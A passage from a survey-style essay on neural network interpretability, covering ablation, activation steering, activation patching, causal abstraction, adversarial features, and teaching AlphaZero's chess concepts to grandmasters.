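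The method has other limits. It has directions only for single tokens, so concepts that take several tokens require an extension. The lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. Most of the experiments are on Anthropic's own models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

### Checking a fluent description

A researcher can also prompt a language model to describe its own activations in sentences. These descriptions are the most readable but also the hardest to trust, because the model can write a plausible description that is wrong.

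One way to check a model's reports about its own activations is to insert a known concept and see whether the model names it. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that somebody might have inserted a thought into its activations, and asked it to report what it noticed. They added the lens's direction for a word, such as "lightning", while the model read the prompt. The model named the right word in most trials. It didn't start writing about lightning earlier in its reply, so the insertion hadn't simply made it repeat the word everywhere. This shows that such reports can be accurate for a strong signal that corresponds to a single word. It is weaker evidence about reports on activations that nobody inserted, where there is no known answer to compare them with.

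Some descriptions have to be tested by what they predict. Gurnee and colleagues report that in safety tests the lens sometimes shows words such as "panic", which they interpret as an emotional reaction. But programmers also use "panic" for a serious software crash. To check whether the word has this meaning here, a researcher can apply the lens to frightening stories without computers and to calm discussions of software crashes. If "panic" appears only for the discussions of crashes, the emotional interpretation is wrong, however well it suited the original prompt.

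When a describer can see the text as well as the activations, researchers also need to test it with the text alone, because its descriptions may come entirely from the text. If its descriptions let a judge predict a unit's activations with a correlation of 0.80, but those it writes from the text alone reach 0.78, the activations have contributed almost nothing. Researchers can also shuffle the descriptions among the units and score them again. A description such as "responds to emotionally significant language" may score nearly as well for the wrong unit as for the right one, in which case it doesn't distinguish between them.

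## Testing whether the network uses the concept

A unit can match a concept perfectly and still have almost no effect on the output, like the stripe unit in the invented zebra network. A unit's activations look the same whether or not later layers use them.

To find out whether the network uses a unit, a researcher has to change the unit's activation and see what happens to the output. This is an *intervention*, and it tests Freiesleben's functional role condition. The researcher can remove the activation, add something to it, or replace it with its value from another input.

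### Removing a unit

*Ablation* is the removal of a unit from the network. The researcher measures the network's accuracy on a set of test inputs, fixes the unit's activation at zero, and measures the accuracy again on the same inputs without retraining. If the accuracy falls, the network depended on that unit for those inputs.

If removing a unit doesn't change the accuracy, the unit may still matter, because another unit may do the same job. Suppose two units each output 4 when an animal has stripes, and the network classifies the animal as a zebra if their sum is above 3. The sum for a zebra is 8. With one unit removed it is 4, which is still enough, but with both removed it is 0. Someone who removed one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters. Some components start doing a job only after the ones that normally do it are removed. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues removed the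 components that GPT-2 normally uses to complete certain sentences with a person's name, and found that other components then did much of the same job.

A fall in accuracy can mislead too, because zero may be an abnormal value for the unit. For example, a unit might always output between 4 and 6, and the next layer might subtract 5 from it. The next layer normally works with values between −1 and 1, but setting the unit to zero gives it −5. Accuracy may collapse for that reason alone, even if the difference between 4 and 6 carried no useful information. Researchers therefore often set a unit to its average instead, which here is 5. With groups of units, however, averages can form an abnormal combination. If one unit outputs 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, another does the reverse, and each animal appears in half the photographs, both averages are 0.5. No photograph of a single animal produces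 that combination.

### Removing units from scene classifiers

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed units one at a time from several image classifiers, including a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Earlier work had found that units which respond selectively to one class are no more important to overall accuracy than other units, which suggested that studying selective units might be a waste of time.

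The new experiments confirmed the finding but also showed why it is misleading. In the AlexNet trained on places, removing a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one percentage point. For example, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Even a loss of that size in one class lowers the average over 365 classes by only 0.14 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

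The researchers also removed units in groups, each time adding the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

Zhou and colleagues picked these units because removing them did the most damage, so the result doesn't show that units matching a concept are the ones that matter for it. In a smaller experiment, they trained a classifier to predict which kind of place a unit's removal would hurt most, based on the unit's overlap scores with about 1,200 labelled concepts. On two copies of AlexNet that they hadn't used for training, the prediction was right for about 39% of units. That is far better than guessing among 365 classes, so the concepts a unit matches are some guide to its role, though most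 of the predictions were wrong.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, did a similar experiment on VGG-16, a larger classifier trained on the same 365 kinds of place. They ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by the damage each did on training photographs, then measured the damage from removing groups of them on other photographs. This keeps units that ranked highly by luck from inflating the result. For ski resorts, the four most damaging units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four reduced the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Larger removals gave these results:

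| Units removed | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most damaging | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first column of results and 0.27% in the second. The network therefore relies mostly on these 20 units to recognise ski resorts, and very little on them to recognise anything else. The other classes showed the same pattern. When the researchers removed the 20 units whose loss did the most damage to each class, accuracy on that class fell to 53.0% on average. However, *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units were important for most classes, some only for specific classes, and some for none.

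One would expect a ski resort detector to use snow and mountains, but the researchers again chose the units by how much damage removing them did, and looked at their labels afterwards. In a second experiment in the same paper, Bau and colleagues chose units by their concept, using a network that generates pictures of churches. They ranked the units in one layer by how well their activations overlapped with trees in the generated pictures, and removed the top 20. Across 10,000 pictures, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed, and the network filled in walls and windows where the trees had been. This is good evidence that the units help to draw trees in particular. Since nearly half the tree pixels remained, other units must help too.

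*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* reports similar evidence from image recognition. Researchers silenced groups of units in a network, chosen by what they respond to, such as faces. The more strongly the units had responded, the more recognition suffered, with a correlation of −0.61 between activation and the effect of silencing.

### Is the effect small?

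Freiesleben found the 2018 experiments unconvincing. He puts the average loss for a class at around 8% and treats the 50% loss as an extreme case. He infers that removing all 37 units labelled "airplane" in Network Dissection's ResNet would probably make it only slightly worse at detecting airplanes, and he counts this as evidence that the units don't represent airplanes.

He is right that removing most single units does little damage. But we can't safely infer from this what removing 37 units together would do. In the stripes example, removing both units changed everything even though removing either one alone changed nothing. The group experiments also suggest that removing units together can do serious damage, since removing 20 of VGG-16's 512 units brought accuracy on a class close to guessing.

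They don't refute him, because those 20 units were the ones whose removal did the most damage, not the ones that shared a label. To settle the question, someone would have to remove every unit labelled "airplane" and measure the effect on scenes such as airfields and hangars. The tree experiment is the closest to this, and Freiesleben calls earlier work of this kind on image generators a strong step in the right direction. The evidence suggests that a concept's role usually depends on a group of units. That supports his main claim, that networks don't represent human concepts in single units, but it makes his guess about the 37 airplane units look doubtful.

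### Adding a direction

*Steering* pushes the activations along a direction that supposedly stands for a concept:

**a**′ = **a** + *α***v**

Here **v** is the direction and *α* is the strength, which the researcher chooses. If **v** is (0.6, 0.8) and *α* is 5, activations of (2, 1) become (5, 5). If the output then shifts towards the concept, the direction can cause the behaviour. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge latent passed this kind of test.

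Even if changing the activations along a direction changes the output, the network may not use that direction when nobody interferes. In the zebra network, the stripe unit has a weight of only 0.01, and a plain horse scores 0. If a researcher adds 400 to the stripe unit, the score rises to 4, above the cutoff of 3, and the network classifies the horse as a zebra. This doesn't show that the network normally recognises zebras by their stripes, because the stripe unit never exceeds 4 on a real photograph and so adds at most 0.04 to the score.

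One precaution when changing activations is to keep them within their normal range. When Bau and colleagues tried to add doors to the generated churches, they set each of 20 door units to a level it exceeds in only 1% of positions. The network drew doors whose size and style suited the building, most easily where there was already a window. The same intervention almost never produced a door in trees or in the sky. Later layers evidently take the surroundings into account, so a failed intervention doesn't prove that a direction is unrelated to the concept.

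### Detecting a concept and producing it

*AxBench*, whose detection results appeared earlier, also tested steering. For each of 500 concepts, the researchers gave the language models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B ordinary instructions and steered them towards the concept as they answered. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

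score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with ratings of 2, 1 and 1 scores 3/2.5 = 1.2. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, so a model can't do well by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignoring the instruction.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
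| SAE latents | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latents chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best at detecting concepts and among the worst at steering the network to produce them. This makes sense because training a probe rewards any direction that separates the examples, including one that later layers ignore. Similarly, the two rows for SAE latents use the same dictionaries, but choosing latents with labelled examples made detection much better and steering slightly worse. ReFT-r1, the best steering method that works on activations, trains one direction for both detection and steering.

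With every method, stronger steering also made the model worse at following instructions, so researchers have to balance how strongly the concept appears against the model's other abilities. One would expect this if large additions push activations outside their normal range.

The SAE scores may understate how well the latents can steer. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of the latents, and *AxBench* acknowledges that poor descriptions partly explain the low scores. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead labelled latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched each latent to the tag that best fitted the posts that activated it, and chose a separate steering strength for each latent. The latents then steered about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively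 little compute and scored 0.615 in *AxBench*, but not as well as prompting.

Their method included a filter for latents with a clear effect on the output. Dropping it made little difference, so labels based only on correlation predicted causal effects fairly well. This result is more favorable to SAEs than those in the table. However, Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches from each site. Their result shows that steering with some latents moves the output towards the labeled concept, but someone who needs a particular concept may not find a latent for it. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

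### The same latent in different contexts

A latent can be very important to the output and still be hard to steer with. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed latents from three kinds of SAE trained on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. In one task, the prompt gives labels to sets of arbitrary words, such as "find" for the set "produce" and "smell". The model then sees a jumble of words containing one of the sets and has to answer with that set's label.

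An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so a researcher who removes a latent has to separate its effect from the reconstruction error. Suppose an activation is 10, the reconstruction is 9 and the latent contributes 2 of that. Without the latent, the reconstruction is 7. A researcher who compared this with the original 10 would attribute a change of 3 to the latent, although 1 of that is reconstruction error. Hoang and colleagues added the error back, which gives 8 and the correct change of 2.

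The researchers selected latents that were active on nearly all the prompts for a task. One dictionary had nine such latents for the word task. Removing all nine reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on prompts that the model had previously answered correctly. Removing nine other latents with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average, so the loss didn't come simply from removing nine active latents. Across four tasks and three dictionaries, accuracy fell by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, always more than in the matched controls. This is strong evidence that the model uses these latents. It doesn't show that any descriptions of them are correct, because the researchers chose them for being active throughout a task rather than for matching a named concept.

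Next, they removed latents one at a time, each in up to 64 contexts, and recorded how the score of every word in the vocabulary changed. Removing a latent always changes the layer's activations along the same direction, but the later layers can turn this into different changes in the output. For example, a latent that helps the model copy a word may raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. They had selected a latent for one of the four tasks in 239 cases, and removing it changed the scores in a consistent direction in only three of them.

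Among latents involved in recalling which country a city is in, only 25 of the 10,632 with enough data had a consistent effect, even though the facts don't change from prompt to prompt. About a fifth had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. The criteria were strict and many latents fitted none of the categories, so these proportions are only a rough guide. The study also covers just one layer of a small model. But it gives a plausible reason why steering with a single latent is unreliable, even when the latent has a clear description and removing it does a lot of damage.

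### Replacing an activation

The third intervention, often called *activation patching*, uses two inputs. Suppose one prompt gets a language model to name the country Paris is in, and another does the same for Tokyo. The researcher runs the Tokyo prompt and records some of the activations. She then runs the Paris prompt, replaces the corresponding activations with the recorded ones, and checks whether the answer changes from "France" to "Japan". If it does, the activations she replaced carry information that determines which of the two answers the model gives.

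The replacement values come from a real input, so they are less likely to be abnormal than zeros or large additions. But the more activations she replaces, the less she learns from the result. If she replaces every activation in a layer, the model will answer "Japan", but she won't learn where the country is represented. RAVEL, the test that Hoang and colleagues used to find their country latents, therefore also checks that the replacement leaves other attributes unchanged. The model should give Japan as the country but still give the right language and continent for Paris.

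Replacing the value along a direction can mislead even when the direction seems to fit perfectly. For example, a network might have two units. The first outputs 4 for the Tokyo prompt and 0 for the Paris prompt, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second outputs 0 for both prompts, but the model would answer "Japan" if it rose above 1. A researcher tests the direction (0.71, 0.71). The value along it is 0 for Paris and 2.83 for Tokyo, so it distinguishes the cities. When she replaces the Paris value with the Tokyo value, the activations become (2, 2), and the model answers "Japan" because the second unit is now above 1.

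The direction passed tests of both correlation and causation, even though the first unit has no effect on the answer and the second unit doesn't distinguish the cities. The intervention changed the answer by activating the second unit, which neither prompt activates. She would discover this by replacing the units one at a time, since neither replacement would change the answer.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

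The tests so far have each concerned one concept. *Causal abstraction*, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021, tests a whole explanation. The researcher writes a human-readable algorithm and maps each of its variables to a part of the network. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if matching interventions on the two always give matching outputs.

Take a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. The proposed algorithm first computes *s* = *x* + *y* and then outputs *s* + *z*. The network has four hidden units:

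*u*₁ = *x*, *u*₂ = *y*, *u*₃ = *z*, *u*₄ = *x* + *y*

Its output is *u*₁ + *u*₂ + *u*₃, so *u*₄ has no effect.

Both the algorithm and the network give 6 for the input 1, 2, 3. To test the mapping, the researcher takes a second input, 4, 5, 9, for which *s* is 9. If she puts this value into the algorithm while it processes the first input, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12.

A probe would point her to *u*₄, which always equals *s*. But when she replaces *u*₄ with 9, the network still outputs 6, so this mapping fails. She then tries mapping *s* to *u*₁ and *u*₂ together. Replacing them with 4 and 5 gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which matches the algorithm's output. The match holds for any two inputs, so the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under the second mapping.

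With a real network she can't try every pair of inputs, so she tests a sample and reports how often the outputs match.

### Several algorithms for one network

Another algorithm computes *t* = *y* + *z* first and then outputs *x* + *t*. For the second input, *t* is 14, so putting it into the calculation for the first input should give 1 + 14 = 15. If the researcher maps *t* to *u*₂ and *u*₃ and sets them to 5 and 9, the network outputs 1 + 5 + 9 = 15. This algorithm also passes for any two inputs.

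The two algorithms use different concepts, one the sum of the first two numbers and the other the sum of the last two. The network adds all three at once, so neither algorithm describes it better. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed that this also happens in small networks trained to compute logical functions. They listed every possible explanation and found that several algorithms could match one network, and that one algorithm could match different parts of it.

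They suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. That is reasonable for an engineer, since both addition algorithms correctly predict the result of every intervention they cover. It's less satisfying for someone who wants to know which concepts the network uses, because she can say that the network behaves as if it computed *x* + *y*, but not that it computes *x* + *y* rather than *y* + *z*.

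### When the mapping does the work

The second objection is more serious. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction limits how complicated the mapping can be. Consider an absurd algorithm for the same task:

*v* = *x* × (*y* + 1)

output = *v* ÷ (*y* + 1) + *y* + *z*

For positive inputs, it gives the right sum. For the input 1, 2, 3, *v* is 3, and for 4, 5, 9, *v* is 24. Putting 24 into the first calculation gives 24/3 + 2 + 3 = 13.

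Suppose the researcher now reads *v* from the network as *u*₁ × (*u*₂ + 1). To set *v* to 24 without changing *y* or *z*, she has to set *u*₁ to 24/3 = 8. The network outputs 8 + 2 + 3 = 13, which again matches, and it would match for any other positive inputs too. But the network never multiplies one input by another. The mapping does all the multiplying and dividing, as a powerful probe can do computation the network hasn't done.

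Denis Sutter and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2025. Under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any algorithm. They even found mappings that perfectly matched an algorithm to language models that had random weights and couldn't do the task.

In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from a simpler definition that doesn't involve interventions. They call a model interpretable to a person if she gets the same result whether she translates the model's inputs into her own terms and reasons from there, or lets the model run and translates its output. If she is free to choose both the translation and the reasoning, every model is interpretable in principle.

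### Restricting the mapping

The usual reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as single units or weighted sums of units. This restriction rules out the absurd algorithm, because no weighted sum of the four activations equals *x* × (*y* + 1) for every input. It doesn't distinguish *x* + *y* from *y* + *z*, since both are weighted sums.

Barbiero and colleagues instead restrict what the translation can mean. They call a translation sound if the translated term applies to the same objects as the original. "Red" can become the Latin *rubrum*, for instance, but not *unum*, which means "one". This would stop a researcher from calling *v* "the sum of the first two numbers". But she could still call it "*x* times one more than *y*", which is accurate, so soundness alone doesn't exclude the absurd algorithm. A check for soundness is also only as reliable as the objects used in it, as in the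 basketball example.

Researchers can also use evidence from outside the mapping. They can read the weights of the addition network and see that it only adds. The hand-built curve circuit shows that this kind of check is possible in a real network, though laborious. An easier check is to fit the same kind of mapping to a network with random weights. If the algorithm matches that network just as well, its match with the trained network is not evidence of what the trained network learned.

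Allowing only weighted sums makes sense if networks store concepts as directions, but that is still a hypothesis. If a concept takes another form, as the angle of a curve may in InceptionV1, a researcher who tests one direction at a time could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use it. If she allows more complicated mappings to catch such cases, she needs another way to show that the network, and not the mapping, is doing the computation.

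## Where human concepts do not fit

A researcher who can't find a concept in a network may have looked for it in the wrong form, or the network may not have it. Training rewards correct outputs, and a network can produce those without using the same concepts people do.

### The argument from human tasks

Many researchers still expect networks to contain human concepts. Freiesleben reconstructs their reasoning in four steps:

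1. Networks can do things that only people could do before, such as classifying videos or writing text.
2. People rely on concepts to do these things. They see pictures as made up of objects, for example.
3. To do the same things, networks must have developed the same concepts.
4. Networks hold these concepts in their weights, units or layers.

The argument fails because "must" is too strong. The small network that implemented MYCIN's rule got all eight cases right without a direction for "rod". Freiesleben's example is a network that distinguishes sweaters from shoes. It could rely on their shapes, or on cues that people also use, such as pleats and shoelaces. It could also rely on a typical sweater texture that people ignore, or on a background colour that happens to appear with sweaters in one collection of pictures. Any of these cues might give high accuracy on new pictures from the same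 collection.

He therefore assesses three assumptions separately: that networks work well, that they learn human concepts, and that they store these concepts in single units.

He accepts, on practical evidence, that neural networks work well. The standard theorems about learning offer no guarantees for models this flexible. On his account, a well-trained classifier approximates the probability of each answer given the input, and that goal is defined without reference to concepts.

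The evidence that networks learn human concepts is mixed. Results from TCAV suggest that they do. Engineers also routinely adapt a network trained on one task to another with little new data. This wouldn't work if the network had learned only the quirks of its first dataset, so its features must be general, but they need not be human. The main evidence against human concepts comes from *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to make a network get them wrong. In a well-known case, noise too faint to see made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Freiesleben argues that a network with all and only the human concepts wouldn't make this mistake, because the animal's shape should outweigh any gibbon-like texture. He concludes that networks probably learn some human and some non-human concepts, and speculates that the useful concepts people don't use outnumber the ones they do.

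He considers the evidence for single units weak, partly because of the low overlap scores and small ablation effects described earlier. He also cites experiments by Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, who added a term to the training loss to encourage or discourage units' selectivity for particular classes. Discouraging selectivity could improve accuracy, while encouraging it reduced accuracy. So a network can perform well without selective units. It may still have them, and the experiments don't show where else it represents concepts.

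### Predictive patterns that people do not use

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that predict the right answer but that people can't see, so these examples are not simply malfunctions.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function *f* that turns an input **x** into a number. With two classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is *useful* if the average of *y* × *f*(**x**) is above zero, so the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. It is *robust* if this average stays above zero even when an adversary changes every input slightly in the most damaging way.

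Suppose a network tells sweaters from shoes by adding two features, one for outline and one for texture. A positive total means sweater and a negative total means shoe. Both features are 1 for sweaters and −1 for shoes, so a sweater scores 2. A change to the image too small to see can move the outline feature by at most 0.1, but it can move the texture feature by 2, so the texture feature, though useful for classification, is not robust. If both features move this far toward shoe, the sweater scores 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and the network classifies it as a shoe.

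The researchers tested whether real pictures contain such features, using a standard collection of small photographs. They might take a picture of a dog, pick another class at random, such as "cat", alter the picture almost imperceptibly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and relabel it "cat". They did this to the whole training set, so to a person the pictures looked unchanged but mislabelled. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

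The new network had good accuracy. The labels had almost no connection with what people could see in the training pictures, so the network must have learned from the tiny alterations. Those patterns must also occur in real photographs of cats, or they wouldn't have helped on the test.

A companion experiment used a training set that contained mainly the features relied on by a network trained to resist adversarial changes. An ordinary network trained on this set was accurate and fairly hard to fool. A network trained on a set built from an ordinary network's features was also accurate, but almost as easy to fool as usual. Both results held when the new network had a different design from the original, so the images were not just encoding one network's weights.

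This is strong evidence that useful, invisible patterns exist, but weaker evidence about how much an ordinary network relies on them when it can also use visible features such as a cat's ears. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that some adversarial examples have other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the patterns are real, useful features, and points out that they came from supervised models. If they helped only supervised networks, they would reflect the training method more than the properties of cats.

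The result is also relevant to synthesised images, which researchers make recognisable by ruling out fine, noisy patterns. According to Ilyas and colleagues, methods like this hide features that the network uses. They conclude that better explanation methods alone cannot make explanations of an ordinary network both faithful and readable, and that the network itself has to be trained differently.

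### Stand-ins for concepts

In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) takes a position between crediting networks with concepts and treating them as mere curve fitting. He starts from an undemanding account of concepts that allows some animals to have them. The parrot Alex, for example, could tell whether two objects had the same colour or shape, even if he had never seen them before. On one version of this account, having the concept "red" requires a contrasting concept, such as "blue", and at least two concepts of another kind to combine with them, such as "square" and "round". Concepts are also fairly stable, but experience can revise them.

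Boge hesitates to credit networks with even this much, partly because of the kind of mistakes they make. He also thinks conscious experience sometimes helps explain how people use concepts, and there is little evidence that networks are conscious.

Boge proposes that networks develop *functional concept proxies*. These are parts of a network that give it the abilities concepts give people, or better ones, but that sometimes fail in ways that show they differ from human concepts. A unit that identifies pandas in ordinary photographs but fails when someone adds invisible noise would be a good candidate.

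Boge named his problem after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the body language of the people around him. Machine learning researchers use the name for networks that succeed by exploiting irrelevant cues. Boge worries about the opposite case, in which a network succeeds because it has found something real that scientists have no concept for. AlphaFold2 predicted protein shapes to within experimental accuracy in two thirds of the test cases in a 2020 competition. A staff member at Foldit, a protein-folding game, wrote that an earlier version had improved predictions without directly increasing anyone's understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure.

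The idea of a proxy usefully corrects labels such as "panda detector". But people misapply their concepts too, as when an optical illusion fools them, so a failure alone can't show that something is only a proxy. Researchers would have to decide which failures count, and they could easily disagree. Boge doesn't claim to have a general argument that every network develops proxies.

Olah and colleagues make the strongest case that human concepts do fit neural networks. In InceptionV1, they found a car detector that combines units for windows, car bodies and wheels. This is better evidence than a unit that merely responds to cars, because the weights also contain some of what people know about cars, such as that they have wheels. As Räz argues, relations like these are part of a concept's meaning.

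The car detector doesn't meet Boge's full standard, since nobody has shown that the network can freely recombine "car" with other concepts. But it is hard to explain as a coincidence. The disagreement is partly about how typical units like this are. Freiesleben calls Olah and colleagues perhaps the strongest proponents of the view that single units store concepts, yet they reported units that respond to both cats and cars. They also found that in the layer after the car detector, InceptionV1 spreads its information about cars over units that mostly respond to dogs.

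### One concept in several places

A layer can represent a concept without having a unit for it. In an invented example, three units each respond to a different breed of dog, with an activation of 4 for that breed and 0 for the others. A car activates all three at 2. The pictures that most activate each unit would all be of dogs, but the three activations add up to 6 for a car and 4 for a dog, so the next layer can detect cars by checking whether the sum is above 5. Two breeds appearing together would add up to 8, and the next layer would wrongly detect a car because of the interference that comes with superposition.

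A concept may also be spread across several layers. In the experiment on reused networks that Räz cites, performance was worse when only some of a run of middle layers were kept fixed than when all of them were, which suggests that neighbouring layers had come to depend on each other. If so, searching one layer at a time will find only part of the representation.

Even a direction that seems to fit can contain more than one concept. In *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, Schut (2025) tested concept vectors on artificial pictures of coloured, patterned shapes. When red shapes were more often triangles, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" became entangled. "Red" then got a higher TCAV score for the class of striped triangles, although that class isn't defined by colour.

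The number of categories can also differ. Some languages have many more colour words than others. Räz discusses work by Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues, who found that real colour vocabularies closely match the ones that best balance precise description against the number of distinctions speakers have to keep track of. Räz suggests that a network's hidden layers may strike a similar balance, depending on how many classes the network has to predict and how much room it has. He admits that this is speculative, and researchers dispute the theory behind it. If he is right, a network might have three categories where people have one, and even a better search wouldn't find an exact match.

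### The days of the week

Some features need more than one number. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. In a simplified version, a model represents each day by two numbers, the cosine and sine of its angle:

| Day | Angle | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
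| Wednesday | 103° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 206° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 309° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

This arrangement is convenient for working out dates. To add two days, the model can turn the circle by 103 degrees, which takes Monday to Wednesday and Sunday to Tuesday, with no special rule for the end of the week. Engels and colleagues showed that the circle affects the output. When they changed only the part of the activations that contains it, the models gave different answers to problems such as which day comes two days after Monday.

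A researcher who tests one direction at a time could easily miss the circle. The first number is the same for Tuesday and Sunday. The second is different for every day, but sorting the days by it from lowest to highest gives Saturday, Sunday, Friday, Monday, Thursday, Tuesday, Wednesday, an order that appears meaningless.

Probes would not reveal the problem either. The direction for Monday is (1, 0), and a probe that checks whether the value along it is above 0.8 will identify Monday perfectly. Similar probes work for the other six days, so she might conclude that the model has seven separate features. But removing the Monday direction by setting the first number to 0 would also disrupt the other days. Thursday, for example, would become (0, 0.43), which points closer to Wednesday than to Thursday.

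The curve manifold described earlier presents the same difficulty, so the 2026 method that found it matches concepts to small blocks of directions. This is less simple, because a researcher who names a block "day of the week" still has to work out what each position in the block means, and that gets harder with more directions.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

If a network has features that people have no concept for, people might be able to learn them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They looked for concepts in AlphaZero that players didn't have, whereas earlier work had probed it for concepts that players already knew.

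The researchers began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve something the program had learned late. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines it had considered. They then searched for a direction that used as few activations as possible and along which the preferred line consistently had higher values than the worse ones.

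Suppose a layer has three activations. Subtracting their values in a worse line from those in the preferred line gives (2, −1, 0) after one move and (1, 3, 0) after the next. The direction (1, 0, 0) gives differences of 2 and 1, so it passes, but (0, 1, 0) fails because its first difference, −1, is negative.

This produced many candidates, and two filters removed most of them:

- *Teachability*: the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate the concept, then checked whether it chose the full version's move more often in new positions of the same kind. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped significantly less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
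- *Novelty*: they tried to reconstruct each direction from patterns of activation that occur in AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns that occur in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

The novelty filter measures what happens in human games, which isn't quite the same as what people know, because players may understand an idea but rarely get the chance to use it.

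Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
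| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

All four grandmasters improved, which is encouraging, but each by only a few puzzles. They may also have learned something more general, such as to look for strange moves when a puzzle comes from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. A comparison group that studied random AlphaZero positions would have tested it directly. The researchers used this comparison for the AI student but don't describe one for the grandmasters.

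It is also hard to say what the players learned. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness later made a queen sacrifice worthwhile for White. In another puzzle for the same concept, White prepares to sacrifice a pawn near its own king. The researchers describe the common idea as improving the placement of pieces while exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, but acknowledge that it isn't clear exactly what unites the two examples.

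Because this approach doesn't put the concept into words, a grandmaster may be able to use the concept but can't easily explain it to anyone else. Under Freiesleben's definition, it becomes a human concept only when someone can communicate about it. Learning from examples also brings back the basketball problem, since a player may have picked up a different idea that fits the same puzzles. The method can also miss concepts that don't correspond to a single direction.

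### New words for machine concepts

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people should coin words for what they find in networks. In 2017, for example, OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would give the network's version of sentiment its own name, such as *sentiment*ₘ, to remind people that it probably differs from the human concept in ways nobody has worked out.

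One objection to coining new words for these concepts is that people can describe anything with existing words if they use enough of them. Proponents reply that long descriptions are too clumsy to build on. Without the word "house", for example, it would be hard to form "houseboat" or "courthouse". Another objection is that larger models will come to share our concepts anyway. Proponents expect the concepts to diverge once machines outperform people, because by definition people don't yet know how to do what such machines can do. AlphaZero lends this some support, but it is still a prediction.

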